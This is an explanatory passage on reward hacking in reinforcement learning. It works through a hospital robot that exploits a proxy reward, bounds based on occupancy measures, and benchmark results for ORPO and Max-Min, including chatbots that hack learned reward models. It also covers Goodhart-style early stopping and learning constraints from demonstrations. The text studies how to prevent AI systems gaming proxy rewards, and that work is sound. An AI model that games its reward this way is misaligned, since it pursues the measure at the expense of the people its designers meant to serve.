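The linear program protects people only from harms that someone has written down as costs. Suppose the robot gains a third route, through a hospital garden. The designer gives each step in the garden a reward of 3 because the path is smooth and saves battery power, but overlooks the patients who rest there and assigns no cost. If the designer had counted the disturbance to patients, the reward would have been −5. With the corridor limit of b = 0.1, the program sends the robot through the garden on every trip. The average specified reward is 1.42 and the corridor cost is 0, but the true average reward is −2.37.

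The occupancy measure x does show that something may be wrong, because the robot would spend 47% of its discounted time in a place that earlier robots hardly visited. Designers can use this information by keeping x close to the occupancy measure of a base policy (an existing or trusted policy), or by inferring the permitted region from the behaviour of several safe demonstrators. Both methods can prevent harms that nobody listed, but only if the base policy or the demonstrators already avoid them.

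### Do constraints only move the problem?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constrained reinforcement learning moves the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints and weights. The garden example supports their point, since a designer who forgets the patients when writing the reward will probably also forget them when writing the costs.

The objection is weaker for known harms. As with the corridor, the owner can set a limit without choosing a penalty for each visit, and the limit still applies when the reward changes. Designers can also learn some constraints from demonstrations instead of writing them by hand.

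Staying close to a base policy also requires choosing which policy to use and how close to stay. If the base policy uses the corridor on every trip, staying close to it preserves that harm. A designer can combine cost limits for the known harms with a penalty on distance from the base policy for the forgotten ones. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposed penalty is convex in x, so the combined problem is a convex CMDP.

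### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Let r be the true reward, which nobody has written down, and r̃ the proxy reward that the designer uses. Laidlaw and colleagues call r̃ a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with r over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by that policy's occupancy measure x₀. (They write r for the correlation.) The proxy may be arbitrarily wrong in states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits.

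Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy that correlates with the true reward earns less true reward than the base policy. This threshold is definite, but it is low if the base policy is poor. Requiring correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

A reward learned from data can meet the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues show that ρ is at least 1−ε if the learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the true reward's variance.

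Suppose the hospital's old robot took the long road on 89% of trips, the corridor on 10% and the garden on 1%. With this base policy, ρ = 0.65, so the designer's reward is a correlated proxy. The base policy has an average true reward of 0.493, while always taking the garden has one of −2.37, so the garden policy is reward hacking.

The correlation can also be misleadingly high. Both rewards are 0 at the junction, where the robot spends more than half its time whatever it does, and this agreement raises ρ. Over the three routes alone, which are the robot's only options, the correlation is −0.10.

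### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance between the two occupancy measures with the χ² divergence,

χ² = Σ (x(s,a) − x₀(s,a))²/x₀(s,a).

It is zero if the tables are equal and grows quickly when the new policy often visits pairs that are rare under the base policy. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of r and r̃ under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 gives

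(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [(proxy gain)/σ̃ − √((1−ρ²)χ²)],

where each gain is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's. The theorem requires the new policy to visit no state–action pair that the base policy never visits.

Dividing by σ and σ̃ puts both gains in units of the ordinary variation in reward. The square-root term is the part of the proxy gain that could be spurious. It grows with distance from the base policy and shrinks as the correlation increases.

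The proof has three steps:

1. Shift and rescale r and r̃ to get z and z̃, which have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The difference z̃ − ρz then has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1−ρ².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure from x₀ to x can change the average of any function by at most its standard deviation under x₀ times √χ².
3. Apply this to z̃ − ρz. Its average under x is at most √((1−ρ²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

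The policy that always takes the garden has χ² = 99. Its proxy reward rises by 1.46 standard deviations, but the square-root term in the bound is 7.52. The bound therefore allows its true reward to fall by up to 9.3 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 4.1.

The designer cannot maximise the true reward directly, but can maximise

Σ x(s,a)r̃(s,a) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1−ρ²).

If the lower bound is positive at the solution, the true reward must have risen. For the robot, λ is 0.46 and the solution is the base policy, so the robot is safe but doesn't improve. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every ρ between 0 and 1, even when another policy would improve both rewards.

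Choosing a smaller λ to get some improvement would be a mistake here. Without the corridor limit, any λ below 0.168 makes the robot take the garden route on at least 17% of trips, and its true reward falls from 0.493 to 0.395 or less.

The formula for λ also needs care when the base policy never enters the garden. The two rewards then agree everywhere this policy goes, so ρ = 1 and λ = 0. With no penalty, the robot is kept out of the garden only by the theorem's requirement that it visit nothing the base policy doesn't. A programmer who implements the penalty without this requirement gets no protection in this case, which is also where the designer knows least.

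### Why similar actions are not enough

A common alternative penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities in each state. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the controller chooses insulin doses and the proxy reward prioritises the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its actions look similar at each step, but the effect accumulates until the patient's typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures shows the difference because they include those glucose levels.

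Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on the average action difference can rule out reward hacking in every MDP. This holds for a broad family of divergences, scaled in any fixed way. Their construction includes a good state that the agent leaves for a bad one and cannot return to. The base policy leaves the good state with probability 1−γ at each step, and the hacking policy leaves with twice that probability.

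| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving per step, base policy | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of leaving per step, hacking policy | 2% | 0.2% |
| Difference in actions in the good state (KL divergence) | 0.0039 | 0.0004 |
| Good state's share of the time in the two states, base policy | 50% | 50% |
| Good state's share of the time in the two states, hacking policy | 33% | 33% |

As γ approaches 1, the average difference in actions per step goes to zero, but the harm does not. The discounted sum of these differences over the whole run stays at about 0.13 for both values of γ, so a designer who penalises them should use the sum, or make the penalty weight grow with the effective horizon.

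### Five tests of the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It cannot calculate χ² exactly in a large environment, so it trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio x/x₀, which ORPO uses to estimate χ². ORPO then lowers the proxy reward at steps with a high ratio and updates the policy with PPO.

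They tested it in five environments:

- In traffic control, autonomous cars merge onto a highway. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on commute time. Without a penalty, a car stops on the ramp and blocks those behind it, so that highway traffic can keep moving fast.
- In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
- In glucose monitoring, the proxy favours cheap treatment over the patient's health.
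- In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one.
- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them appear watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
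|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

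In glucose monitoring, the penalty on states and actions recovered 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, while the penalty on actions did slightly worse than the base policy. But in traffic, a penalty on states alone was clearly worse than one on actions and barely improved on the base policy. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states rather than χ², and it recovered only 21% of the gap. In the gridworld, ORPO scored higher than training on the true reward, so the last row is not a reliable upper limit.

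The weight affects these results considerably. In glucose monitoring, only three of the seven weights tested for the χ² penalty on states and actions beat the base policy. The weakest gave −164.0 and the strongest −113.3. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weight using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not do.

### Two challenges to ORPO

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise this way of choosing the weight. They also found that ORPO's policies still visited some state–action pairs that the base policy never reaches. They attribute this to a discriminator that was trained too little to recognise such pairs. Training it longer greatly reduced these visits in some environments.

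Their own method, Max-Min, plans for the worst true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain divided by σ̃, the guaranteed true gain divided by σ is

ρg − √((1−ρ²)(χ² − g²)).

For the garden policy, the newer bound is −6.5, closer to the actual −4.1 than the earlier bound of −9.3. However, both bounds are positive for the same policies, those with g above √((1−ρ²)χ²), so the newer bound guarantees a larger gain but doesn't identify any more policies as improvements.

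Liu and colleagues report that Max-Min achieves better worst-case rewards than ORPO on the same five kinds of task. Max-Min is trained on that criterion, so part of the advantage is expected. The worst-case scores exclude runs that reach pairs the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a more basic check in gridworlds. For each gridworld, it compares a frozen safe policy, a policy trained on the flawed reward and a policy trained on the true reward, and tests whether any penalty weight would rank the true-reward policy above the other two. The weight has to be high enough to rank it above the flawed-reward policy but low enough to rank it above the safe policy. In many cases, no such weight existed over ten seeds.

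Passing this check would not be enough either. Without a corridor limit, the hospital robot's best policy under the true reward is to always take the corridor. With λ = 0.1, this policy scores higher than both the base policy and the garden policy. But a mixture of 83% corridor and 17% garden scores higher still, even though its true reward is lower than the base policy's.

### Language models

Developers often train chatbots against a reward model learned from people's preferences, with a penalty for straying from the original model's answers. In the usual single-turn setup, a prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the chatbot writes one answer. The answer has no influence on which prompts appear, so the occupancy measure is

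x(prompt, answer) = μ0(prompt) × π(answer|prompt).

The factor μ0 is the same for both models, so it cancels from the ratio x/x₀. Closeness in actions and closeness in occupancy are then the same. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL versions of the two also agree if each word or word fragment counts as a separate action, because only one sequence leads to any given text.

The language-model test therefore compares only χ² with KL. The KL penalty scored 16.81, close to the 16.94 for χ², but was less consistent. When another language model judged the answers against the original model's, the χ² version won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every seed. The KL version ranged from 12% to 54%, and Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the low result to reward hacking. KL penalizes large departures from the base policy less because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies'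 frequencies. If a policy makes each of its choices 100 times as often as the base policy does, its KL divergence is 4.6 and its χ² divergence is 99.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect comparisons of actions and comparisons of occupancy to give different results once developers train agents over several turns or with tools. This depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the complete transcript, the KL versions agree even when replies are random, because each reply has the same probability under both policies and cancels. The χ² versions can differ because the probability ratios between the policies multiply from turn to turn. If twenty choices each become 1.1 times as likely, the transcript becomes 6.7 times as likely.

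If the state is instead the contents of a database, many transcripts can lead to the same state. An agent may word its commands differently from the base policy and leave the same records. An action penalty would discourage this harmless change, while a penalty on the database's states would not.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested multi-turn training with a simulated user. The reward model scored each reply using the conversation so far, so it could have penalised repeated tricks. Reward hacking still continued, partly through the same patterns as in single-turn training, such as stacking several questions in one reply. The experiment did not compare occupancy penalties with action penalties, so it does not show which would work better for agents trained over multiple turns.

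### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier explanation based on the occupancy polytope. Any reward is a linear function of x, so it rises fastest in one fixed direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it has to turn along that face, and the true reward may start to fall.

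Suppose the garden is only a mild nuisance, with a true reward of 1.2 per step instead of the proxy's 3, and the robot starts by choosing all three routes equally often. Along the steepest path, the robot first replaces safe-road trips with garden trips. When no safe-road trips are left, the path turns and the robot replaces corridor trips too.

| | Safe road | Corridor | Garden | Proxy reward | True reward |
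|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.947 | 0.663 |
| Turning point | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.263 | 0.695 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.421 | 0.568 |

Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping training early. If the angle between the two directions is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance travelled through the polytope falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value. (The printed pseudocode reverses this inequality.) After the turn, the robot's rate of gain is half the maximum. The true angle is 79°, whose sine is 0.98, so the rule stops training at the turning point. A designer who believed the angle was at most 20° would let training continue, because sin 20° is only 0.34.

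Karwowski and colleagues tested many small MDPs with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Early stopping prevented every such drop, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop before any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most would keep rising. The 19.3% comes from random pairs of rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often rewards written by people fail.

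### Learning the limits from demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) addresses the missing cost more directly. Its method, CoCoRL, uses demonstrations from agents that may pursue different, unknown goals but all respect the same unknown limits. It estimates each demonstrator's feature expectations and takes their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages, as the safe set.

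The reasoning relies on expected cost being linear. If every demonstrator's average cost is at most b, then so is any weighted average of their costs. Every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull therefore meets every limit, linear in the features, that all the demonstrators meet, even though nobody has stated the cost or b.

Suppose one hospital porter always takes the safe road and another takes the corridor on 20% of trips. With one feature for each of the three routes, the hull contains the policies that use the corridor on 0–20% of trips and never enter the garden. The real limit of b = 0.1 would allow 21%, so the robot gives up very little by staying in the hull. It also avoids the garden, even though no one thought of the patients.

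The designer can keep the problem a linear program by adding one non-negative weight for each demonstrator, requiring the weights to sum to 1, and adding linear equations that set the robot's feature expectations equal to the weighted average of the demonstrators'.

This protection fails if the features cannot distinguish the garden from the safe road. The demonstrators must also be safe, because one careless porter who always takes the corridor would extend the hull to include every mixture of corridor and safe road.

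The estimates need many runs as well. Allowing a violation of up to ε with failure probability δ requires more than

d log(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1−γ))

sampled runs per demonstrator, where d is the number of features, n the number of limits and k the number of demonstrators. For ten features, two limits, 20 demonstrators, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 33,000 runs each. A stricter version uses confidence intervals to guarantee exact safety, but it takes more computation and can be too cautious in practice.
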